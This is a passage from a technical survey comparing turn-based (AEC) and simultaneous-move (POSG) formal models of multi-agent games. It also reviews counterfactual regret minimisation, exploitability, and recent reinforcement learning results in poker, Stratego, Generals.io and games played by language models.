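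The environment agent resembles the chance player, and Terry and colleagues draw the comparison themselves. Neither has goals, and both follow fixed rules, but they work differently:

| | Chance player | Environment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its turn | Picks one of several outcomes | Takes the null action, after which the state may change at random |
| Probabilities | Listed at each chance node | Contained in $T_0$, which depends on the present state |
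| Record | The outcome becomes part of the history | Only the new state remains |
| Updates without randomness | Not needed | Can carry them out, such as resolving moves that agents chose earlier |
| Other randomness in the model | None | Rewards, observations and turn order can also be random |

A chance node's probabilities can depend on the whole history, so PettingZoo overstates the difference when it contrasts these "static" probabilities with the "evolving" dynamics of its environments. In practice, someone defining a game tree has to write the probabilities down, while the programmer of an AEC environment can generate randomness in any way they like.

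In most PettingZoo environments, the environment agent doesn't appear in the code. The program updates the environment as part of the preceding agent's step.

### Converting between the two models

Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Agent Environment Cycle Games* that a model in which agents take turns can represent simultaneous moves. In their construction, the agents put their actions in a queue, and the environment agent then carries them all out together.

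Take any POSG with $N$ agents. A state of the new AEC game consists of a state $s$ of the POSG and one slot for each agent's action:

$$(s, a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_N)$$

One step of the POSG then becomes $N + 1$ steps of the AEC game:

1. Agent 1 receives its observation and chooses an action, which goes into the first slot. The state $s$ doesn't change, and nobody receives a reward.
2. Agents 2 to $N$ do the same in turn. Their observations don't depend on the actions that other agents have just queued, so acting later gives no advantage.
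3. The environment agent draws a new state $s'$ with the POSG's own probability $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_N)$, and every agent receives its POSG reward.

We still need to show that the state probabilities and rewards match in the two games. Both games start in the same state. Suppose that after $t$ steps of the POSG and $t(N+1)$ steps of the AEC game, each state $s$ has the same probability in both. The agents then receive the same observations with the same probabilities, so they choose each combined action with the same probability. The next state comes from the same transition function, so the state probabilities match again after $t + 1$ steps of the POSG and $(t+1)(N+1)$ steps of the AEC game. By induction, they match for every $t$. The rewards also match, because each agent gets one POSG reward per cycle and nothing in between.

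Terry and colleagues compare this to a card game in which everyone places a card face down in turn and the players then reveal them together. A tree also uses hidden sequential moves, but all its branches stay separate after the round, while the AEC game can return to a state it has visited before. With ten agents and five actions each, the slots multiply the formal number of states by $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$, but a program only has to store ten extra numbers.

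If a program applies the discount factor at every AEC step, it discounts a two-player game three times per round, so $\gamma = 0.99$ becomes an effective discount of about 0.97 per round. Discounting once per round avoids this.

Conversely, every AEC game provably has an equivalent POSG. The POSG's states record the AEC state, whose turn it is and the rewards from the latest step. Every agent submits an action at each step, but the transition function ignores all except the current agent's, so the others are dummy moves.

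Converting an AEC game to a POSG can give agents extra information if they can remember past observations. In an AEC game, an agent receives an observation only on its own turn, but in a POSG every agent receives one at every step and can count the steps. In the earlier coin game, each of two players guesses whether it went first. Each player is right half the time in the AEC game. In the converted POSG, both players can submit "first" on the first player's turn and "second" on the other's, and always be right. The equivalence holds if policies use only the current observation, which is how Terry and colleagues define a policy.

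### Order in Cleanup

If the two models can represent the same games, the choice between them depends mostly on which is more convenient and which leads to fewer mistakes. Terry and colleagues support their choice with two mistakes they found in popular environments.

One was in an open-source version of Cleanup, a game about shared resources. Agents earn rewards by collecting apples, but apples grow only if someone cleans the river. To clean it, an agent fires a beam up to five tiles long, with a parallel beam on either side. Each beam cleans the first dirty tile it hits and stops there.

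Suppose two dirty tiles lie one behind the other. One agent can reach both, while the other can reach only the near one, and both fire in the same step. The program has to process one of them first:

- If the agent with the shorter reach goes first, it cleans the near tile. The other agent's beam then passes over that tile and cleans the far one.
- If the agent that can reach both goes first, its beam stops at the near tile. The other agent has nothing left to clean, and the far tile stays dirty.

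The agents' positions and actions are the same in both cases, but the number of clean tiles depends on which agent the program calls number 1. Programmers call this a race condition. The code chose at random when two agents tried to enter the same square, but it didn't do the same for the beams, and the error went unnoticed for years.

In an AEC interface, the second agent would see the clean tile before choosing an action, so it wouldn't act on an outdated view of the river. Terry and colleagues conclude that such interfaces prevent this class of bug. That is true if agents actually act in sequence. But if the programmer queues the actions to imitate simultaneous play, the environment must still process the beams in some order at the end of the cycle, and the same bug can recur.

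### Timing in Pursuit

The other case is Pursuit, in which eight agents chase 30 evaders that move at random on a grid. Each pursuer sees only a 7 × 7 area around itself. When pursuers surround an evader, using the edges of the grid if necessary, each pursuer that helped receives a reward of 5. A pursuer that touches an evader receives 0.01.

The original code moved the pursuers, then the evaders, and then checked for captures, so an evader that the pursuers had just surrounded could escape before the check. The same good move by a pursuer therefore sometimes earned a reward of 5 and sometimes nothing, depending on the evader's move, which the pursuer couldn't control.

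Part of the pursuers' reward comes from the evaders' random moves. A POSG interface hides this because each agent receives one combined reward after everyone has moved. An AEC game reveals it by assigning each reward to the step that produced it. Terry and colleagues removed this part of the reward by swapping two lines of code, so that the program checked for captures before the evaders moved.

They then trained agents with and without the change, using two standard learning algorithms. With the change, agents trained using Ape-X DQN, a large-scale relative of Q-learning, collected 22.03% more reward on average, and those trained using PPO, a policy gradient method, collected 16.12% more.

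These averages come from only four runs of each kind. The change helped every time with Ape-X DQN, but if the runs formed four pairs and the change had no effect, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 16. The change may also have made the game easier, because when surrounded evaders can't escape before the check, the same pursuers can score more without learning anything new.

Both cases are evidence against interfaces in which all agents step at once, not against trees. Terry and colleagues say they focused on the POSG because almost all interfaces were based on it, while OpenSpiel was the only major one based on the extensive form. A tree would have made both problems easier to see, because it would put the two cleaning agents' moves in an explicit order and the evaders' moves at chance nodes after the pursuers' decisions.

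A better reason not to use a tree for Pursuit is that the tree would be enormous. If each of the 30 evaders can move in four directions or stay still, a single round of evader moves has $5^{30}$, or about $9 \times 10^{20}$, possible outcomes.

Taking turns is slower because a program has to call the AEC interface once for every agent. Terry and colleagues expect noticeable slowdowns with more than about 10,000 agents. The POSG interface needs only one call per step, and a neural network can process all the observations together. PettingZoo offers both interfaces and can convert between them with some restrictions. For example, it can convert an AEC environment to the POSG interface only if the environment updates once, at the end of each cycle.

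### Games between language models

Researchers who build games for large language models face the same choice, with the added difficulty that players act by writing text. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni et al., 2026) describes a competition in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents to play four games. The paper's formal model resembles a POSG, with states, observations and a transition function, but adds an active-player function that gives the set of players who must act in each state.

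This function lets one model cover all four games without dummy moves:

- In Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide troops among battlefields, both players are always active.
- In a three-player version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all three are.
- In Codenames, a word-guessing game for two teams, one player acts at a time.
- In Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles, only certain roles act at night, while all the surviving players act during the day.

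The FOSG's player function does the same job.

Like the textbook tree, the MindGames model has rewards only at the end, which made learning harder. In2AI, the team that won both divisions of the three-game track, used reinforcement learning to train a fairly small model with eight billion parameters. Much of the team's work was on assigning credit for the final result to individual steps. For Colonel Blotto, it replaced the win or loss with a score based on the fraction of rounds won. For Codenames, it judged each clue by the guesses that followed and left out clues that led to no guesses.

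In2AI's model finished ahead of GPT-5, a much larger model that another team had used with prompts alone. In2AI also selected its training opponents carefully and tuned its settings for each game, so the result doesn't show how much the reward assignment contributed. Still, it shows that a learner can divide credit for the outcome among parts of a game even when the game's formal model gives rewards only at the end.

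*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-player alternating Markov game. Player 1 acts in one set of states, $S_1$, player 2 acts in another, $S_2$, and every move leads to the other player's set. This suits games with strict alternation, but it can't represent a player moving twice in a row.

Their state is the whole dialogue so far, and each move adds the player's message to the end:

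$$s_{t+1} = [s_t; a_t]$$

He and colleagues call their model a Markov game, but two different dialogues never lead to the same state, so the model has the structure of a tree. A learner gets none of the savings from merging histories unless its neural network generalises between similar dialogues.

He and colleagues also found the final result too noisy and infrequent a signal for long games. They have each player write down its guesses about what the opponent intended, what the opponent expects the player to do, and what the opponent will do next. During training, a language model compares these guesses with the opponent's actual reasoning and moves, and scores each turn from 0 to 1. Their full method, which includes combining these scores with the game's returns, improved performance by 22.1% on average across their games.

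### Why free text doesn't fit on a tree

A tree needs a branch for every possible action, and free text has too many. Suppose a language model builds its messages from 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of possible 20-token messages is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

No program could list the branches of even this single turn, and no neural network could have a separate output for each, as OpenSpiel's numbered actions would require. He and colleagues call the set of possible outputs "effectively infinite" and conclude that traditional search and tables won't work.

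We could make each token a separate move, so a 20-token message becomes 20 consecutive moves by the same player. Each node then has 50,000 branches, and a language model already assigns each one a probability. A program can easily follow one path through this tree, as it does whenever the model writes something. It still can't visit every path, so it can't perform backward induction or compute exact best responses.

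Another approach is to merge messages that have the same effect under the rules. This works well for Colonel Blotto, where a valid move is a division of troops. There are 1,771 ways to divide up to 20 troops among three battlefields, so a round has about 3.1 million outcomes, which is large but manageable for a computer.

The merged tree also needs a branch for messages that break the rules, because language models send them often. In the final stage of the competition, 38.6% of Codenames games ended when a player gave an illegal clue, an outcome that a tree drawn from the official rules alone would omit. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the set of all possible texts from the smaller set that is valid in each state, and specify what happens after an invalid message.

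Merging actions that have the same effect under the rules fails when players can talk. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate with each of the other two, so one round has only $4^3 = 64$ combinations of decisions. But the players exchange messages before they decide, and these can contain any text. Messages have no effect under the rules, so a promise to cooperate and a threat to defect would be merged, even though the other players respond to them differently.

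## How well does reinforcement learning work on games defined as trees?

Poker and most board games offer a short list of legal moves at each turn, so they avoid the problem that free text causes. In several of these games, programs trained by reinforcement learning now beat the best human players. The differences between a game tree and an MDP have been less of an obstacle than one might expect, partly because game theorists and reinforcement learning researchers estimate almost the same quantity.

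### Counterfactual value

In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the average return after taking it, given that the agent has reached the present situation. In a game with hidden information, that situation is an information set $I$. Let $q_i(h, a)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff if it takes action $a$ at history $h$ and everyone then follows their policies. The player doesn't know which history in $I$ has occurred, so the ordinary value weights each one by its reach probability:

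$$Q_i(I, a) = \frac{\sum_{h \in I} \eta^{\pi}(h)\, q_i(h, a)}{\sum_{h \in I} \eta^{\pi}(h)}$$

The counterfactual value keeps the probabilities of chance and the other players, written $\eta_{-i}(h)$, but leaves out player $i$'s own. It also doesn't divide by the total:

$$q_i^c(I, a) = \sum_{h \in I} \eta_{-i}(h)\, q_i(h, a)$$

The value is "counterfactual" because it is computed as if player $i$ had chosen the actions that lead to $I$, whatever its actual policy. Schmid points out that, unlike a value in reinforcement learning, it isn't conditional on reaching $I$.

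Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the 2 and faces a bet. The first player always bets the 3 and bets the 1 one time in three. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the two possible histories are:

| First player's card | Chance × first player | Payoff from calling | Payoff from folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/6 × 1 = 3/18 | −2 | −1 |

The counterfactual value of calling is

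$$\frac{1}{18} \times 2 + \frac{3}{18} \times (-2) = -\frac{2}{9}$$

and the counterfactual value of folding is $\frac{4}{18} \times (-1) = -\frac{2}{9}$. The weights add up to 4/18, or 2/9. Dividing by this total gives −1 for both actions, which is what the second player really expects to lose on average in this position.

The same division works in any game with perfect recall. The reach probability of a history splits into two factors, $\eta^{\pi}(h) = \eta_i(h)\, \eta_{-i}(h)$. With perfect recall, player $i$ has made the same moves at every history in $I$, so $\eta_i(h)$ has a single value $\eta_i(I)$ throughout the set. It cancels from the ordinary value:

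$$Q_i(I, a) = \frac{\eta_i(I) \sum_{h \in I} \eta_{-i}(h)\, q_i(h, a)}{\eta_i(I) \sum_{h \in I} \eta_{-i}(h)} = \frac{q_i^c(I, a)}{\eta_{-i}(I)}$$

where $\eta_{-i}(I)$ is the sum of the weights. The two values therefore always rank the actions at an information set in the same order. If player $i$'s own policy never leads to $I$, the first fraction is 0/0, but the second still makes sense.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

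Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) uses these values to compute equilibria. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. It works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.
2. Calculate the counterfactual value of every action at every information set.
3. Find each action's regret, which is its value minus the average value under the current policy: $r(I, a) = q_i^c(I, a) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid I)\, q_i^c(I, b)$.
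4. Add this to a running total for that action.
5. Choose each action next time with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, choose all actions equally often.
6. Repeat from step 2. At the end, return the average of all the policies, with each one weighted by the player's own probability of reaching the information set.

In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player might hold the 1. Everyone chooses at random in the first round, which gives betting a counterfactual value of −1/6 and passing −5/12. The regrets are therefore 1/8 for betting and −1/8 for passing, so the player always bets in the second round.

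By then, the second player has switched to always calling with the 2 or the 3. Betting is now worth −2/3 and passing −1/3. Since the current policy always bets, the new regrets are 0 for betting and 1/3 for passing, which brings the totals to 1/8 and 5/24. In the third round, the player bets with probability

$$\frac{1/8}{1/8 + 5/24} = \frac{3}{8}$$

The policy can keep swinging like this, as in the bluffing cycle described earlier, but the average settles down.

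Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. This lets the program treat each information set separately. After $T$ rounds, the average regret is at most

$$\frac{\Delta\, |\mathcal{I}_i| \sqrt{A}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the player's best and worst payoffs, $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ is its number of information sets, and $A$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regrets are below $\varepsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by abandoning its average policy.

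The reach weights matter because the other players' policies change between rounds. In the example, the second player faces a bet while holding the 2 twice as often in the second round as in the first, so the second round counts twice as much in that player's totals. Ordinary values would give both rounds equal weight. Zinkevich and colleagues define "counterfactual utility" with the division included, then multiply the weight back in when they calculate regret. Most later papers use the undivided version.

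### The connection to policy gradients

In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is its value minus the policy's average value. Dividing a regret by $\eta_{-i}(I)$ gives the advantage, and Murphy describes regret as the counterfactual version of an advantage.

Policy gradient methods adjust each probability according to its effect on the expected return. If we store the policy as a table of probabilities, that effect is

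$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial \pi_i(a \mid I)} = \eta_i(I)\, q_i^c(I, a)$$

The only new factor is the player's own probability of reaching $I$. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a tabular version of advantage actor-critic, a standard policy gradient method, is equivalent to one form of CFR.

The extra factor can stop the policy from improving at some decisions. If the first player always bets when it holds the 3, it never has to respond to a bet after passing with the 3. The gradient at that decision is therefore zero and the policy there stops improving, whereas CFR keeps improving it.

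But the factor also makes sampling easier. When a learner plays out games, its probability of reaching each information set already includes its own choices, so a policy gradient method can use the results directly. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) gives this as the reason counterfactual values are hard to use with sampled games. CFR has to divide out the learner's own probabilities, which causes the noise described earlier for outcome sampling.

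### Measuring exploitability

To compare learning methods, we need a score that doesn't depend on which opponents happen to be available. Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent could win. In a two-player zero-sum game, let $B_1$ be the highest expected payoff that player 1 could get against player 2's policy, and $B_2$ the highest that player 2 could get against player 1's. A common definition is then

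$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{B_1 + B_2}{2}$$

Exploitability is the average amount a best-responding opponent wins if it plays each side half the time, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, against a player who chooses every action at random, a best-responding first player would win 1/2 unit per game and a best-responding second player would win 5/12, so the exploitability of random play is 11/24, or about 0.46. Some papers, including one by Milec and colleagues, add the two winnings without dividing by 2 and would report 11/12.

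Beating other programs is weaker evidence. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" beats "always scissors" every time, although an opponent can exploit both completely.

### Poker and the first Stratego programs

Zinkevich and colleagues applied CFR to two-player limit hold'em, which has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ game states. They grouped similar hands to get a smaller game with $1.65 \times 10^{12}$ states. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a best-responding opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, compared with the 750 lost by a player who always folds. But that figure of 2.2 holds only in the simplified game, and an opponent who distinguished more hands might have won more.

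CFR then became the basis of the best poker programs. In 2015, a variant produced a nearly exact solution to two-player limit hold'em. DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus did so with six players in 2019. These results show that the tree is useful for computing good policies. They are weaker evidence about agents that learn only from experience, because the programs relied on being given the rules and the odds of the cards.

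Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has far too much hidden information for those methods. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of human experts without any search. DeepNash ranked third on the Gravon games site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

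### Seven algorithms on five games

Many researchers believed that ordinary policy gradient methods couldn't cope with hidden information, because learners that train against each other can go round in circles. They therefore developed more specialised methods. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) tested this belief in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. They tested four specialised methods:

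- NFSP trains a reply to the average of the opponent's past policies.
- PSRO keeps a growing collection of policies, works out an equilibrium among them, and trains a new reply to that mixture.
- ESCHER adapts CFR to neural networks. It avoids the noisy division by learning values for full histories, including the hidden cards.
- R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash, adds a penalty that steadies the learning.

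They compared these with three general policy gradient methods: PPO, a relative called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). At each information set, MMD chooses the policy that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(a) - \alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

KL measures how much two policies differ. The first term favours actions with high ordinary values, the second keeps the policy close to a reference policy $\rho$, usually random play, and the third keeps it close to the current policy $\pi_t$. PPO has similar parts, since it usually includes a bonus for randomness and limits the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO would do as well as MMD if researchers tuned it properly.

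Their formal model is equivalent to an extensive-form game with perfect recall, but it uses the notation of reinforcement learning. It has states, actions, observations, a transition function, a reward after every action, a function that specifies whose turn it is, and a fixed last time step. The transition function includes the randomness, so there is no chance player. A policy depends on the player's whole sequence of observations and actions, which guarantees perfect recall. As in the standard tree, only the player about to act receives an observation.

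The five games are large for this kind of test:

| Game | Nodes in the tree | Information sets | Value to first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice (two five-sided dice each) | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

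The last four games use 3 × 3 boards on which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to use an occupied cell has to pick another one or, in the "abrupt" versions, loses the turn. In Dark Hex, the first player can win every time without seeing any of the opponent's pieces.

Researchers had mostly measured exploitability in much smaller games, such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. OpenSpiel's best-response program ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 GB. Rudolph and colleagues wrote a program that uses a representation about 1,000 times more compact than the tree and computes the exact exploitability in under two minutes.

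For each of the seven algorithms on each game, 50 combinations of settings were tried, each with three random seeds. The best five combinations were then run again, each with ten new seeds. That makes 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs, or 7,000 in total, each lasting ten million steps.

None of the four specialised methods did better than the general ones. NFSP and R-NaD came close to them or matched them in a few cases, PSRO was mostly far behind, and ESCHER was far behind in every game. PPO, PPG and MMD performed about equally well. The direct matches gave a similar picture. These are MMD's average winnings per game, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1:

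| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

PPO's settings may explain why it did badly in earlier papers. The general methods did best on average when the weight on the bonus for randomness was between 0.05 and 0.2, but the default in seven popular software libraries is between 0 and 0.01. Those defaults are enough for many single-agent tasks, but a poker player who stops randomising becomes easy to exploit.

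Rudolph and colleagues say they haven't established their hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar, and the researchers tested only one version each of NFSP, PSRO and CFR with neural networks, although dozens of variants exist. Preliminary runs also suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after ten million steps, so the algorithms' ranking could change with longer training.

The comparison also covers only methods that learn from sampled games. CFR is still far more accurate when a program can use the whole tree. On Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, one CFR variant reached an exploitability of about 0.0004 after 512 passes, while MMD reached about 0.14 after ten million steps. This second comparison is uneven because each CFR pass covers the entire game, but there is little reason to use the less accurate policy for a game of this size with known rules.

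### Beating the best Stratego player

Policy gradients have also worked in games too large for any exact method. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one.

Ataraxos learned entirely by playing against itself. Its training began with large policy updates and strong penalties for deviating from random play, and reduced both as it continued. The penalties keep the policy from cycling, but it can't get close to an equilibrium unless they shrink.

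Ataraxos also searches before each move. The poker methods described earlier track a probability for every possible hand, which is practical for the 1,326 hands in hold'em but impractical for Stratego, which has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of the pieces. Ataraxos instead samples plausible boards using a second neural network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. It tries each candidate move on these boards, plays on for up to 40 turns using its own policy for both sides, and averages the predicted results. It then makes one more MMD update, for the current decision only, and picks its move from the updated policy. The search takes about 1.3 seconds per move.

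Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. It used about 1/500 of the computation and about 1/30 of the practice games that DeepNash needed, so it learned more from each game and also ran faster.

If the two sides had been equally strong and the games independent, a result at least this lopsided among the 16 decisive games would happen about once in 3,900 matches. Niemeijer could also study the program's play over three weeks, while the program didn't adapt to his. But no one can compute exploitability in a game this large, so Ataraxos may have weaknesses that he didn't find.

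Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques in three other games. Their programs won all four 50-game series against top players of Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side. They also set new records in Hanabi with two to five players and beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which one player faces a team of two.

### The same method without a tree

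In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report a similar result for a game they model as a POSG. In Generals.io, two players move armies at the same time on a map they can only partly see. After seven days of training on four GPUs, their agent beat the two strongest human players, 189–67 and 32–18.

Researchers trained an agent with PPO and rewarded it only at the end of each game, as in a textbook game tree. Learning was ineffective at first because an untrained agent almost never captures the opponent's base by accident. The researchers therefore started with the two bases two to six steps apart and gradually increased the distance to the normal 17 or more. The difficulty of learning from a final result therefore isn't specific to trees, and researchers can sometimes solve it by changing the practice games instead of adding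 rewards.

PPO's success in both kinds of game also suggests that the choice of formal model affects learning less than one might expect. In either model, the agent receives its own observations, chooses an action and eventually gets a reward.

### Solvers designed by a language model

Researchers are still improving CFR. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the algorithm's code and had it repeatedly rewrite the parts that add up regrets, derive the next policy from them, and average the policies. They kept the versions with the lowest exploitability on four small training games.

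They then tested the best version against seven existing forms of CFR on 18 games, including the four from training. It had the lowest exploitability in 15 games and was among the top three in all 18. One of its most useful changes was to leave the first 500 of 1,000 rounds out of the average, so that poor early policies don't affect the final one.

Some of the other changes mostly helped on the training games. When the researchers kept only the three most important ideas, exploitability was typically about six times higher on the training games but about 24% lower on the other 14. They did the same for PSRO, and both the full and the simplified versions had the lowest exploitability in 12 of the 18 games.

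These algorithms read the whole tree and compute everything exactly, so they don't learn from sampled play. Every game had fewer than 350,000 information sets, and the researchers ran the search only once for each method. The new rules may not work as well with neural networks, whose estimates are much noisier.

### Replacing the neural network

In September 2026, Milec and colleagues kept Deep CFR's method but replaced its neural networks with LightGBM, which fits data using large collections of decision trees (unrelated to game trees). This lowered exploitability in all four small games they tested: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a version of the bidding game Goofspiel.

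In the much larger Flop5 Hold'em, the researchers measured winnings instead. The LightGBM version beat a neural network version of Deep CFR by about a tenth of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand, in matches of two million hands. The LightGBM version took about 15 times as long to train on the same amount of data, but the researchers reduced this to 1.5 times by using about a quarter of the data.

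The results for games with perfect information were less one-sided. The LightGBM agents improved faster than a neural network version of Q-learning, but in Hex, one LightGBM agent levelled off after about 125,000 games while the neural network kept improving. The game's definition stays the same in these comparisons, so they show how much performance can depend on the method for estimating values.

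### Definition, data structure and interface

The tree has worked well as a definition of the problem. Rudolph and colleagues' learners trained on sampled games without needing the complete tree, but the researchers could calculate the learners' exploitability exactly because the tree specifies every possible reply and its probability. With a simulator alone, they could only have estimated exploitability by training opponents.

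Storing the full tree is practical only for small games. Rudolph and colleagues needed a compressed version even for games on a 3 × 3 board. For Stratego, Ataraxos stores only recent positions and reconstructs what a player saw when the training program needs it. It has to keep some history because Stratego's rules against moving back and forth and endless chasing depend on earlier positions.

The evidence about the software interface is mixed. All seven algorithms ran on games in OpenSpiel's format, but Rudolph and colleagues had to add support for self-play to PPO and PPG. The teams behind the Stratego and Generals.io programs wrote their own simulators to run huge numbers of games in parallel on GPUs. The Generals.io simulator reaches 42.8 million turns per second, compared with 8,800 for an earlier simulator on an ordinary processor. Most of that gain comes from the hardware and programming,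 so we can't infer from it whether a tree-based interface is slower or harder to use than the alternatives.

All these games have a finite list of actions, so the results don't cover continuous control, such as steering a car or moving a robot arm. None has more than the six players in Pluribus's poker games, far fewer than the thousands of agents for which PettingZoo's designers expected turn-taking to become slow. Most of the games are strictly competitive, and Hanabi is fully cooperative, so they provide little evidence about players whose interests partly conflict. Generals.io has team and free-for-all modes, but Straka and colleagues trained agents only for two-player games.

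None of these researchers trained the same algorithm on the same game through both a tree-based interface and a POSG interface. That comparison would be the most direct way to measure how the choice of model affects learning.
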